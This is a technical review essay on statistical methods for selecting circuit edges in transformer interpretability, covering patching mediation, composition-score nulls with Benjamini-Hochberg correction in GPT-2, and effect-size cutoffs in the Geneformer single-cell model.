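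Neither of these measures how much of $u$'s effect passes through $v$. The invented cases below show the difference, with effects in logits. The last column is the sum of the two separate effects minus the joint effect.

| Structure | $u$ restored | $v$ restored | Both restored | DI | $M$ | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ acts only through $v$, which carries nothing else | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
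| $u$ acts only through $v$, which also carries other information | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $u$ and $v$ act separately | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The output needs both | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri interpret a large positive DI weight as a sign that $v$ mediates part of $u$'s effect. In these cases, the weight is zero when $v$ mediates everything and $u$ is its only source, and it is 3 when $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. The last token after the last layer is an extreme case. Restoring that node reproduces the clean answer exactly, whatever else is restored, so the DI weight of any edge into it is the whole clean–corrupted gap minus the effect of $u$. The weight is therefore larger when restoring $u$ has no effect than when it helps.

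A different problem with $M$ is that it is zero under full mediation, because restoring $v$ already supplies everything $u$ would have contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in denoising generally, a later node taken from the clean run has already received clean inputs from every earlier layer, so an important earlier component may not need to be restored. The low score of the top CI edges is therefore no evidence against mediation. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are both at the last token, in layers 9 and 11, there is no later token for $u$ to affect, so its whole effect must pass through $v$ and $M$ is exactly zero. The strongest edges in the ten-edge check were in this part of the grid.

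A similar argument may explain the last row of the main table, where 33 edges pass the influence test but necessity is 0.000 with no spread. If a node is the residual stream at the end of a layer, then a last-layer node at any token but the last cannot affect the prediction, because no later layer can move its contents to the last token. Its patch effect is zero on every prompt, so its correlation with other nodes is undefined, and software may treat that as zero and rank the edge low. Earlier nodes can still influence it strongly, but restoring it does not change the output, so its necessity would be zero and $M$ would equal the whole effect of $u$. This matches the row, whose mean $M$ of 0.112 is the highest in the table. The explanation is only a guess, but it shows how an edge can pass the influence test even if its target cannot affect the answer.

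The overlap in the last column of the invented cases is closer to what one wants from paired patching. However, two nodes that each suffice on their own will also overlap under denoising, even if neither influences the other. Overlap suggests mediation only when there is separate evidence that $u$ changes $v$, which the influence score could help provide. The table has no column for the effect of $u$ alone, so readers cannot compute the overlap from it.

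Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the noising version of this quantity between attention heads, on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 small. They examined 36 pairs of heads. In each, one head detects or tracks the repeated name, and the other, an S-inhibition head, uses that information to keep the name movers from copying it. In all 36, ablating one head reduced the other's effect, as expected if they work in series. The overlaps ranged from 0.004 to 0.503 logits, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The smallest overlap is about a thousandth of GPT-2's usual preference for the right name, so with 1,000 prompts an interaction can be statistically significant yet barely matter for the task.

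Other pairs showed the opposite pattern. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers ablated the name movers, so its importance depends on which other heads are working. This is also true of larger groups of heads. Those outside the published IOI circuit add 1.44 logits to the right answer when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated. If necessity in the GPT-2 table is a similar measure, edges with strong influence could have a negative average, like the −0.213 for top PC edges.

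There are two further reasons for the weak output scores, both unrelated to mediation. First, a residual-stream node has 768 dimensions, but the logit of one name responds mainly to a few directions, so restoring $u$ can move $v$ a long way without moving the answer. Second, if $R$ is a share of the clean–corrupted gap, prompts with a small gap will produce very large positive and negative values. Averages of such ratios are unstable, and a few prompts could account for much of the spread. The two slices differ a lot in gap size. In the paper's heatmaps, which average over eight examples, the largest node effects are around 5.5 logits for abba but only 1.25 for second_subject_swap.

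Even a large, stable $M$ would not show that the network needs the edge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patching effect of this kind identifies one pathway sufficient to change the behaviour, and that others may be equally sufficient. Testing necessity requires noising, along with a statement of what stays fixed.

### What the held-out prompts confirm

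For all 50 top edges that CI selected on 50 discovery examples, restoring the source also changed the destination on held-out examples from the evaluation pool. The ordering rule allowed pairs with no route between them, but CI apparently selected none. PC may have selected a few, since five of its edges failed, though those could equally be real edges with weak or inconsistent influence.

The split between discovery and evaluation prompts matters less here because the screen and the test use different scores. The winner's curse inflates the correlations that put an edge on the list, but the test measures activation influence. The influence of one residual-stream position on another also depends heavily on the architecture, which doesn't vary between prompts. The paper reports no influence scores for the discovery pool, so any drop on fresh prompts can't be measured. The choice of prompts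 probably matters much more for mediation and necessity, but the evaluation pool produced no clear result for either.

The fresh prompts were also similar to the old ones. The researchers generated all their prompts from fixed templates, and the two pools contain different examples but not, as far as the paper states, different templates. This is a real limitation for IOI in GPT-2 small. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. Their prompts covered 15 wordings and both name orders, with the answer either before or after the first mention of the repeated name. The GPT-2 circuits fell into two clean clusters by name order, while wording made little difference.

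The two clusters share many components but use them differently. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, receives very different signals in the two cases. When the answer comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the answer comes first, as in "Alice gave Bob a book", there is no such mark, and the head relies on more general structural cues. An edge that carries the mark could pass tests on any number of new prompts with one name order and fail on prompts with the other. Name order may not always be the variation that matters, because the circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, clustered by wording instead.

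A stricter design would hold out a whole kind of prompt as well as individual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for whole circuits in GPT-2 small. For each task it uses 100 prompts for discovery, 100 new ones of the same form for testing, and another 100 with added material, such as distracting objects and places in the IOI sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise varying everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle across the prompts in a confirmatory experiment.

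Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri call their experiments a controlled pilot, not a task-general benchmark, and the edge test covers one task, one model and two corruptions. They conclude that the edges chosen by CI and PC mark causally active locations, but leave open whether a graph of true mediation would be better than a graph of correlations. They propose computing DI for all 7,140 pairs next. The current formula would probably give many of the largest weights to edges whose destination restores the answer by itself, so it would make sense to change the formula first.

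## Edges selected from the weights of GPT-2

In the previous experiment, an edge passed if one position had any influence on another, and most open routes have some. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* addresses the same problem by changing the null hypothesis. It scores GPT-2's head-to-head edges from the weights alone, without running the model, so every prompt is held out from the selection. The score is deterministic, so it has no sampling noise, which makes it less obvious what a p-value for an edge could mean.

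An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can see, then copies value vectors from the tokens that match best. An earlier head can therefore influence a later head's queries, keys or values. The paper treats these three channels as separate edges, so GPT-2's 9,504 pairs of heads give 28,512 candidates.

### The coupling coefficient

Let $W$ be the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it adds to the residual stream. Let $R$ be the matrix through which the later head reads the stream in one of the three channels. The coupling coefficient is

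$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For pairs of heads this is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. The new paper extends it to individual neurons and to the matrices at the model's input and output.

The geometry is easier to see in a second form. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into perpendicular directions, each with its own gain. If $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's total squared gain that lies on its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the same share for the reader's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two, then

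$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

So $C$ is high when the writer puts most of its output into the directions that the reader amplifies most. Suppose the stream has four dimensions, and a writer has gains of 2 and 1 on the first two axes and 0 on the other two. Four possible readers would score as follows.

| Reader's gains on the four axes | $C$ | $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
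| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The chance level of $C^2$ is $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which gives 0.25 here. If one side points in random directions, the squared cosine between any two directions averages $1/d$, and their weighted average has the same mean whatever the gains are. The second reader scores exactly at chance even though it receives everything the writer sends, because it favours no direction over any other. The third scores below chance but still receives part of the signal.

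In GPT-2, $d$ is 768, so the chance level is 0.0013 for $C^2$ and about 0.036 for $C$. Real scores are also well below 1. A head reads and writes through at most 64 directions, and if two heads used exactly the same 64 with equal gains, $C^2$ would be 1/64 and $C$ would be 0.125. A score of 1 requires both sides to use the same single direction. Two heads can therefore be connected even when $C$ is low.

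### Random orientation as the null hypothesis

The natural null hypothesis is that the two heads have nothing to do with each other, so that their directions are oriented at random while the gains stay as they are. The paper calls this the theoretical null. It derives the exact mean and variance of $C^2$ under it, which gives every edge a standardised score:

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[C^2]}}$$

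In GPT-2, 55% of key edges, 61% of query edges and 25% of value edges score at least 2, for an average of 47%. Another 34% of key edges, 27% of query edges and 65% of value edges score −2 or less, meaning the later head reads from directions that the earlier head writes little to. A standard normal distribution would put about 2.3% beyond each threshold.

In a randomly initialised GPT-2, about 2% of edges lie on each side, as they should, so the formula isn't at fault. The score passes the check on an untrained network that the sentiment probes failed. Training moved most pairs of heads away from random orientation.

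But about 13,400 edges have $z \ge 2$, and chance could explain at most about 650 of them. Although nearly all the rejections would be correct, the list would be too long to use as a shortlist.

Even a small departure from chance can be significant against this null. The edge from head 7 in layer 4 to head 10 in layer 8 has a $z$ of 15.7. A perfectly orthogonal pair, with a $C^2$ of zero, would have a $z$ of −36 against the same null, so one standard deviation is about 1/36 of the chance level. The edge's $C^2$ is therefore about 44% above chance, which corresponds to a $C$ of 0.043 instead of 0.036. For this pair, an excess of 6% in $C^2$ would already be significant.

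### Efron's argument for an empirical null

Statisticians working on gene expression faced this problem two decades earlier. *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (Efron, 2004) points out that the null distribution can be estimated from the results when thousands of hypotheses are tested at once, whereas a single test has to take it from theory. If most cases are uninteresting, a null distribution estimated from the central peak of the histogram of results can replace the theoretical one.

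The choice between a theoretical and an empirical null can determine whether a screen finds anything. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level 0.10 to two gene studies, using each null in turn. In a breast cancer study, the theoretical null gave 107 discoveries and the empirical null gave none. In an HIV study, where the central peak was narrower than theory predicted, switching to the empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180.

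Efron distrusts theoretical nulls partly because many effects may be genuine but too small to care about. He considers a case in which 99% of effects are tiny and 1% are large. As the information per test grows, testing against the theoretical null eventually rejects every hypothesis, while testing against the empirical null still picks out the 1%. A screen of weights is already close to that limit because it measures each coupling exactly. Several of Efron's other reasons concern noisy data, such as unrecorded differences between patients, and do not apply to fixed weights.

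Efron therefore prefers the word "interesting" to "significant", and admits that someone has to decide which effects count as interesting. In a study of 444 drug–mutation pairs, the best-fitting model had 61% of effects at zero, 11% clearly large and 29% in between. If the middle group counts as interesting, the analysis returns to the theoretical null and gives about 174 findings. If it counts as uninteresting, the null is wider and almost identical to the one Efron had fitted to the central peak.

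### From 28,512 candidates to 1,051 edges

*The Communication Map* applies this idea separately to each stratum, a group of edges that share a channel and whose heads are the same number of layers apart. Three channels and eleven possible distances make 33 strata, ranging from 1,584 edges between adjacent layers to 144 between the first layer and the last. The paper splits by distance because the geometry of the stream drifts with depth, so nearby components have more in common. A single null for all distances would mostly describe short-distance edges, which are the most numerous.

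Within each stratum $s$, the paper takes the median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. It then computes a robust z-score for each edge $e$:

$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \text{med}_s}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}_s}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. Suppose a stratum has a median of 0.040 and a MAD of 0.004, so its robust standard deviation is 0.0059. An edge with a $C$ of 0.043, like the one above with a theoretical $z$ of 15.7, would have a robust $z$ of only 0.5, and an edge with a $C$ of 0.060 would have a robust $z$ of 3.4.

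Each score then becomes an upper-tail p-value, the area under the standard normal curve above $z_e$. The p-value is 0.31 for the weaker of the two edges and 0.0004 for the stronger. Because the test is one-sided, it can never select a pair of heads with a negative $z_e$, however far below zero it falls. Finally, BH runs at $q = 0.05$ within each channel, on 9,504 p-values pooled from its eleven strata.

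The screen selects 1,051 edges, or 3.7% of the candidates, an average of about 350 per channel. For a channel with 350 selected edges, the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff is a p-value of 350 × 0.05/9,504, or 0.0018, which corresponds to a robust $z$ of about 2.9. The paper reports $z$ cutoffs between 2.8 and 3.2.

At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 53 of the 1,051 edges would be false on average. The fitted curves also predict that about 53 of the 28,512 scores would fall beyond a $z$ of 2.9 if every edge were ordinary.

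### What would make an edge false

Here, a "false" edge is one whose score came from the same distribution as the bulk of its stratum. It may still be coupled far more strongly than expected by chance, and ablating it may change the output. The exclusion of 27,461 edges by BH therefore does not mean that those connections are absent.

The share of head pairs with at least one selected edge rises from 6.4% between adjacent layers to 12.5% at the greatest distance. Because each distance has its own null, this rise means that strong outliers, relative to the usual spread at that distance, are more common among distant pairs. The paper takes the rise as evidence of long-range communication, but it doesn't show that distant heads are more strongly coupled than near ones.

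There is also no obvious experiment whose repetitions the FDR could be averaged over. The closest option would be to retrain GPT-2 from another random start, but the new model's heads would not match the old ones one to one. The 5% is better understood as the error rate under a statistical model of the scores, in which ordinary edges are draws from a normal distribution and the rest are outliers, so it is accurate only if that statistical model is accurate.

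That model assumes that most edges in a stratum are ordinary, and Efron's method assumes that at most 10% of cases are interesting. The selected share of 3.7% is consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because it comes from the same fit. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, worked out how many real signals such a method can tolerate when the scores are independent and the null is normal with unknown mean and spread. If the number of real signals among $n$ tests is well below the order of $n/\log n$, BH with a robustly fitted null performs about as well as BH with the true null. No procedure can both control the FDR and match the power of BH with the true null when the number is well above that order.

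For one of GPT-2's channels, $n/\log n$ is about 1,040, and BH selected about 350 edges. For Pythia-2.8B, a larger model that the paper also maps, $n/\log n$ is about 38,700, and BH selected about 38,400 edges per channel. The number of selected edges is much closer to $n/\log n$ in the larger model, but neither comparison is conclusive because the theorem concerns orders of magnitude. The paper doesn't use the method for edges from the token embedding to the heads, where the assumption clearly fails because nearly every head reads the embedding.

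If too many edges in a stratum are strong, they widen the null distribution they are tested against, which usually shortens the list of selected edges. The paper uses the median and MAD to limit this effect. Refitting the strata with the ordinary mean and standard deviation let outliers inflate the spread by up to five times and removed 61% of the selected edges. Refitting with the interquartile range, another robust estimate, selected 987 edges, 986 of them on the original list.

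That agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both estimates describe the middle of the distribution, while edges are selected from its far tail. Efron warns against estimating the null's spread from quantiles and instead fits a curve to the peak of the histogram. In the drug study, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles gave a spread of 1.47, while the peak gave 1.20. Overestimating the spread makes the list of selected edges too short but doesn't raise the proportion of false ones.

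A more serious risk is that ordinary scores may not follow a normal curve as far out as 2.9 standard deviations. Some skew to the right is plausible, because $C$ cannot fall below zero. Suppose no edge in GPT-2 were exceptional, but the logarithm of $C$ followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then 1.5% of edges would have a robust $z$ above 2.9, about eight times the share expected if $C$ itself were normal. These roughly 430 edges would make up 41% of a list of 1,051.

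The lower tail offers a partial check. Roquain and Verzelen describe methods that assume only a symmetric null and use the number of extreme scores on one side to estimate the false discoveries on the other. In GPT-2, 28 edges lie beyond the mirror image of the selection threshold, which suggests that about 2.7% of the selected edges are false. In Pythia-2.8B there are 5,229, or 4.5% of the number selected. But a right-skewed null would produce many high scores and few low ones, so this check cannot detect right skew, the problem it most needs to detect. Nearly all these low scores are in the value channel, and the paper treats them as genuine avoidance. If they are noise, the false share among Pythia's value edges could be well above 5%.

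Fitting the null also adds error of its own. Efron found that it made estimates of the false discovery rate two to three times as variable near the point where one would draw the line. With 144 independent normal scores, as in the smallest strata, the MAD gives a standard deviation that is typically off by about 10%. A nominal cutoff of 2.9 could then really be 2.6 or 3.2, and the share of ordinary edges that pass differs about sixfold between the two. (The scores are not independent either, since edges from the same head share a matrix.)

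### Other scores give other lists

Correcting for multiple tests does not address the choice of score. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed the same score for GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had shown to interact in the IOI task. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. The signal became clear only after they split each head's matrix into its 64 separate directions. When they scored the directions of one S-inhibition head against the name mover head it influences, one direction was five standard deviations above the average. The full score averages over all 64 directions, so it can miss a connection that uses only one.

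Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the score gives too much weight to directions with high gain. Their alternative ignores gains and measures only how much the two heads' subspaces overlap. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2, the two measures give similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

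Part of that fall is an artefact, because selecting pairs that are high on at least one measure lowers the correlation between the two. Still, many pairs in the top 3% on the composition score alone had little overlap between their subspaces. *The Communication Map* selects 3.7% of its candidates, so its list comes from the range where the two measures differ most. Weighting by gain is defensible, since a direction with almost no gain carries almost no signal. But a researcher who preferred the other measure could follow the same later steps and get a substantially different graph.

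Neither measure depends on the input. The tokens a head attends to change with every prompt, and a strongly coupled pair has no effect on a task if the earlier head never attends to anything relevant. *The Communication Map* states that it charts potential connections, not the information actually sent through them. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses composition scores to describe how well earlier heads' outputs align with what a few decision heads read, and relies on patching for its causal claims.

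### Ablating a community of heads

The paper tests the map causally on groups of heads instead of individual edges. To find the groups, it links two heads if BH selected at least one edge between them, then runs the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities, or groups with many links inside and few to the outside. This gives five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One of them, with 30 heads, contains all five heads that the paper had identified as induction heads from their attention patterns.

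Each test prompt consists of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, and the difference in average loss is the induction gain. In the intact GPT-2, the loss falls from 12.6 to 0.2 nats, a gain of 12.4. Ablating a head means replacing its mixture of value vectors with the average of that mixture over many prompts, so the head still produces an output, but one that carries no information about the current prompt.

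Ablating the whole community removes 94.7% of the induction gain. Ablating random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removes a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9% across five sets. Ablating only the five induction heads removes 60.8%. With five random sets, a permutation p-value could not fall below 1/6, but the gap is wide enough that this limit hardly matters.

The paper ablated only this one of the five communities because its function was already known. The headline figure is less surprising as a result, since ablating any group with all five induction heads would probably have removed most of the gain. Ablating the community's other 25 heads is a better test of its boundary, and this removes 72.9% of the gain, compared with a median of 2.8% for matched random sets. The map did include heads that matter for copying and that a search for induction heads had missed.

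One of the 25 heads attends to the previous token and is a well-known part of the induction circuit. Ablating it alone removes 1.9%. Ablating the other 24 removes 13.5%, but one of the five random sets matched to them removed 36.1%, so on their own they are not clearly different from random heads. Most of the effect appears only when the previous-token head and the other 24 are ablated together, as one would expect if each compensates for the loss of the other. The paper does not report a control that ablates the previous-token head with 24 random heads, which would show how much the choice of those 24 matters.

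The paper repeated the experiment in five more models, with results of varying quality.

| Model | Heads in community | Gain removed | Random sets matched by layer | Random sets from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
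| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(The first row uses a fresh draw of random sets, hence 2.9% instead of 1.9%. A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.)

GPT-2 medium replicates the result cleanly. Ablating only its five induction heads removes just 4.7%, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that they hardly mattered. GPT-Neo does not replicate the result, because ablating random sets of heads does nearly as much damage, and the paper presents this as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community takes up more than half the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched sets therefore had to include 222 of the community's own heads, so only the last column is a fair comparison. In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of the model, and ablating it also raises the loss on ordinary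 text by 4.8 nats, so some of the effect is general damage.

These results don't test individual edges. Ablating a head cuts all its outgoing connections, including those that BH did not select. The Louvain algorithm also depends on the overall pattern of edges, so 50 false ones scattered among 1,051 would hardly change the communities, and 200 might not change them much either. The ablation would probably have succeeded even if the FDR had been well above 5%.

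Some of the paper's other results come closer to individual edges. The previous-token head has the highest key score of any earlier head into each of the five induction heads, which matches the known circuit. The paper also ranked GPT-2's neurons by their coupling into those heads. Ablating the top 100 removed under 1% of the induction gain, while ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. The score therefore contains some causal information about connections into a chosen target, but the ranking used neither an empirical null nor BH.

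Merullo and colleagues tested single channels by deleting one direction at a time from an S-inhibition head's weights. They then measured how much more the name mover attended to the right name than to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring direction usually lowered that difference by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect in one of the four heads. This edit is much narrower than ablating 30 heads, but it still changes what every later component receives from that direction.

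Path patching would show whether edges with exceptional weights also have exceptional effects, because it isolates the effect of a single edge. For each of the 1,051 selected edges, a researcher could draw an unselected control from the same stratum, meaning the same channel and distance, and patch both edges on the same prompts. With 100 prompts, this would take about 210,000 patched runs.

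## Feature edges kept by effect size in a model of cells

Edges can also be selected by the size of their measured effect, without a p-value. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) selects edges this way from millions of candidates in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, so each token is a gene. The cells studied come from K562, a leukemia cell line, and have about 2,000 tokens each.

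The nodes are features from sparse autoencoders that Kendiukhov (2026) trained on each layer's residual stream in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. Each autoencoder has 4,608 features, and only the 32 strongest are active at any one token. Many features respond to genes from a single biological process, such as cell division.

### From one ablation to 1.4 million edges

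To trace the edges from a feature, Kendiukhov sets its activation to zero, removes its contribution from the residual stream, and lets the later layers recompute. The later autoencoders encode the stream with and without the ablation, which gives a change $\Delta_j$ for every later feature $j$. Dividing the mean change across cells by its standard deviation $s_j$ gives a form of Cohen's $d$:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_j}{s_j}$$

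The method keeps an edge if $|d_j|$ is above 0.5 and the change has the same sign as its mean in more than 70% of cells, a share that Kendiukhov calls consistency. An edge from a feature in layer 5 to one in layer 17 covers every route between them.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) first used the method on 200 cells and reported 52,116 edges. The exhaustive study applied the same two rules to all 4,065 layer-5 features that fire on at least one token in a thousand. It used 20 cells, measured the effects at layers 6, 11 and 17, and kept 1,393,850 edges.

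The exhaustive study attributes the earlier 52,116 edges to 30 features, but the earlier paper attributes them to 120, the 30 with the richest biological annotation at each of four layers. (The earlier paper's totals for the four layers add up to 164,872, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

Neither study states how many candidate edges it tested. The exhaustive study had 4,065 sources and 4,608 possible targets at each of three layers, which gives 56.2 million candidates, and it kept about 2.5% of them. Neither study reports p-values for its edges, corrects for the number of edges, or re-tests the selected edges on held-out cells.

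### What the cut admits by chance

With the cell as the unit of observation, $t = d\sqrt{n}$, so 20 cells and a $d$ of 0.5 give a $t$ of 2.24 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.038. If every true mean change were zero and the changes were normally distributed, about 2.1 million of the 56.2 million candidates would pass the cut on $d$. The consistency rule, which requires at least 15 of the 20 cells to agree, would remove roughly half of these and leave about 1.1 million. By the same rough estimate that BH uses, up to 80% of the published edges could be false.

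That figure is probably too high, because many target features may never be among the 32 strongest in these cells, and those features cannot change or pass. The counts by layer also suggest an overestimate. Under these assumptions, noise alone would produce about 375,000 edges at each layer, but only 255,823 passed at layer 17, and 694,646 passed at layer 6.

The earlier tracing used 200 cells, where a $d$ of 0.5 means a $t$ of 7.1, so noise should have produced essentially no edges. Its 30 layer-5 features had about 191 edges each into layer 6 and 62 into layer 17, compared with 171 and 63 in the 20-cell run. If noise had added many edges to the 20-cell run, its counts should have been higher than those in the earlier tracing, unless the 30 well-annotated features have more real edges than most features.

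So the published numbers are not enough to determine how many of the 1.4 million edges are noise. A histogram of $|d|$ would help, since about three quarters of the noise edges would lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Rerunning the method on 20 new cells would help more, because an edge with no average effect would pass again in the same direction only about 1% of the time. The original run took 17.7 hours on a laptop, so a rerun is practical.

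All of this assumes that each cell counts as one observation. The earlier paper defines consistency as a fraction of cells and accumulates the changes across cells, but it doesn't explain how it combines the tokens within a cell. If each token counted as an observation, $n$ would be about 40,000 and $t$ about 100, so noise would appear to be no problem. But tokens from one cell are no more independent than positions in one prompt. If their correlation were 0.5, the 40,000 tokens would be equivalent to only about 40 independent observations, and $t$ would be about 3.2.

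The edge counts suggest that the unit is in fact the cell. Ablation can change at most 64 features per layer at any token, the 32 that were active before and the 32 that are active after. If tokens were the unit, a $|d|$ above 0.5 would require a change at more than a fifth of them, so no source could have more than 320 targets in a layer. The top source has 2,138 targets in three layers, which means over 700 in at least one. (This assumes that the recorded activations are those left after the autoencoder has picked the top 32.)

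### Steady effects and large effects

Every edge in the exhaustive study has the same number of cells, so ranking edges by $|d|$ gives the same order as ranking them by p-value. The cut at $|d| = 0.5$ is therefore equivalent to a significance threshold of 0.038.

This form of $d$ also measures how steady a change is rather than how large it is. A feature that shifts by 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a $d$ of 1, while one that shifts by 5 with a standard deviation of 20 has a $d$ of 0.25. Passing the cut is therefore weak evidence that the target changes much relative to its usual values, and no evidence that the model's output changes.

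This may explain some of the study's hubs, the 72 of 4,065 source features that have more than 1,000 edges each. If a source fires at about the same strength in every cell, all its effects will tend to be steady, so many of its edges will pass even if they are weak. Kendiukhov suggests instead that the hubs are bottlenecks for information.

It also complicates the claim of redundancy in the paper's title. When Kendiukhov ablated two related features together, the combined $d$ was about 0.74 of the sum of the separate values, and for three features it was 0.59. But if the effects were equal, additive, and varied independently across cells, two features would double the mean change and multiply its standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$, giving a ratio of 0.71, and three would give 0.58. These ratios are therefore poor evidence of redundancy. Better evidence is that ablating the third feature often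 added almost nothing once the first two were gone.

### Combining an effect-size cut with BH

With enough cells, BH would keep nearly every edge, whereas a fixed effect-size cutoff would keep only the edges whose true effect exceeds it and drop those that are real but trivial. For this to work, the effect should be measured in meaningful units, such as a share of the target's usual activation, because a tiny change can look large once standardised if it is consistent across cells.

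BH adapts its threshold to the number of tests. To keep 1.39 million of the 56.2 million candidate edges at $q = 0.05$, it would need every kept edge to have a p-value below 0.0012, which corresponds to a $|d|$ of about 0.85. In the earlier tracing, half of the edges had a $|d|$ above 0.92. If the same were true of the 20-cell run, BH would keep about 700,000 edges, or half the list.

The simplest way to combine significance and effect size is to require both. Kendiukhov did this when building the autoencoders, in a test of how features respond when experimenters silence a gene in real cells. A feature counted as responding if it passed a false discovery rate of 0.05 and its effect exceeded 0.5. On average, 2.54 features responded to each of 100 silenced genes. One weakness is that BH controls the share of false discoveries in its whole list, and that guarantee may not hold for the part that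 survives the effect-size filter. The significance test also only checks for a difference from zero, so an edge with a trivial true effect can pass both filters by chance.

A stricter method tests the null hypothesis that the true $|d|$ is at most 0.5, then applies BH to the resulting p-values. For a single edge at a one-sided level of 0.05, the observed $|d|$ would have to exceed about 0.96 with 20 cells, or 0.63 with 200. Correcting for millions of edges would raise both thresholds.

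### Agreement with co-activation and annotation

Kendiukhov's earlier tracing has no held-out test and instead relies on comparing its edges with two other sources of information. One is a co-activation graph, which links features that fire together more often than expected. Between 91% and 95% of the targets of causal edges are also targets in this graph. Kendiukhov takes the overlap as validation of both methods, but almost every feature is a target in the co-activation graph. The last column below gives the graph's targets as a share of the features that ever fire in the layer.

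| Layers | Targets of causal edges | Also co-activation targets | Co-activation targets among all features that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 996 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

Features picked at random would agree about as well. The two graphs also have no source features in common, so the comparison doesn't cover any edges.

The other comparison is with biological databases. Of the edges with annotations at both ends, 52.9% connect features that share at least one term. The paper describes this as far above chance but gives no figure for random pairs. That figure could also be high, because the sources were chosen for their rich annotation and some pairs share more than 140 terms.

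With autoencoders trained on several tissues, the share rose to 68.8% for K562 cells. It was 68.5% for cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung, although the number of edges fell from 8,298 to 5,098. Kendiukhov concludes that the share depends on the autoencoder and not on the cells. The two shares would also be similar if they mostly reflected how often any two of these features have a term in common. Shuffling the targets among annotated features would test this.

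Even with good baselines, neither comparison would be a held-out intervention, because neither ablates the source feature again in cells that weren't used to select the edge. The run on other tissues comes closer. One edge between two DNA-damage features had a $d$ of −3.84 in K562 cells and −1.30 in the other tissues, still well beyond the cutoff. But the paper gives only a few such examples and doesn't report what share of the 8,298 edges passed again.

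Kendiukhov also compared predictions from the edges with experiments that silenced genes in real cells. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs. Predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.038 (p-value below $10^{-92}$), which Kendiukhov calls biologically negligible. This tests whether the edges match biology, and they could be real in Geneformer's network even if they don't.

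### Which tests form one family

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a separate audit, treats significance much more carefully. It examines whether attention weights in Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, reveal which genes regulate which. It applies BH at 0.05 across 95 p-values from 37 analyses and reports 63 as significant.

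The result of BH depends on which tests a researcher puts in one family. Adding tests that are certain to succeed loosens the threshold for the doubtful ones, and adding hopeless tests tightens it. The audit therefore repeats the correction with two other families. One has all 153 entries in the audit's register of tests, including 58 descriptive or bootstrap results, and the other has 27 tests, one main test per analysis. Of 17 headline conclusions, 12 are the same under all three families.

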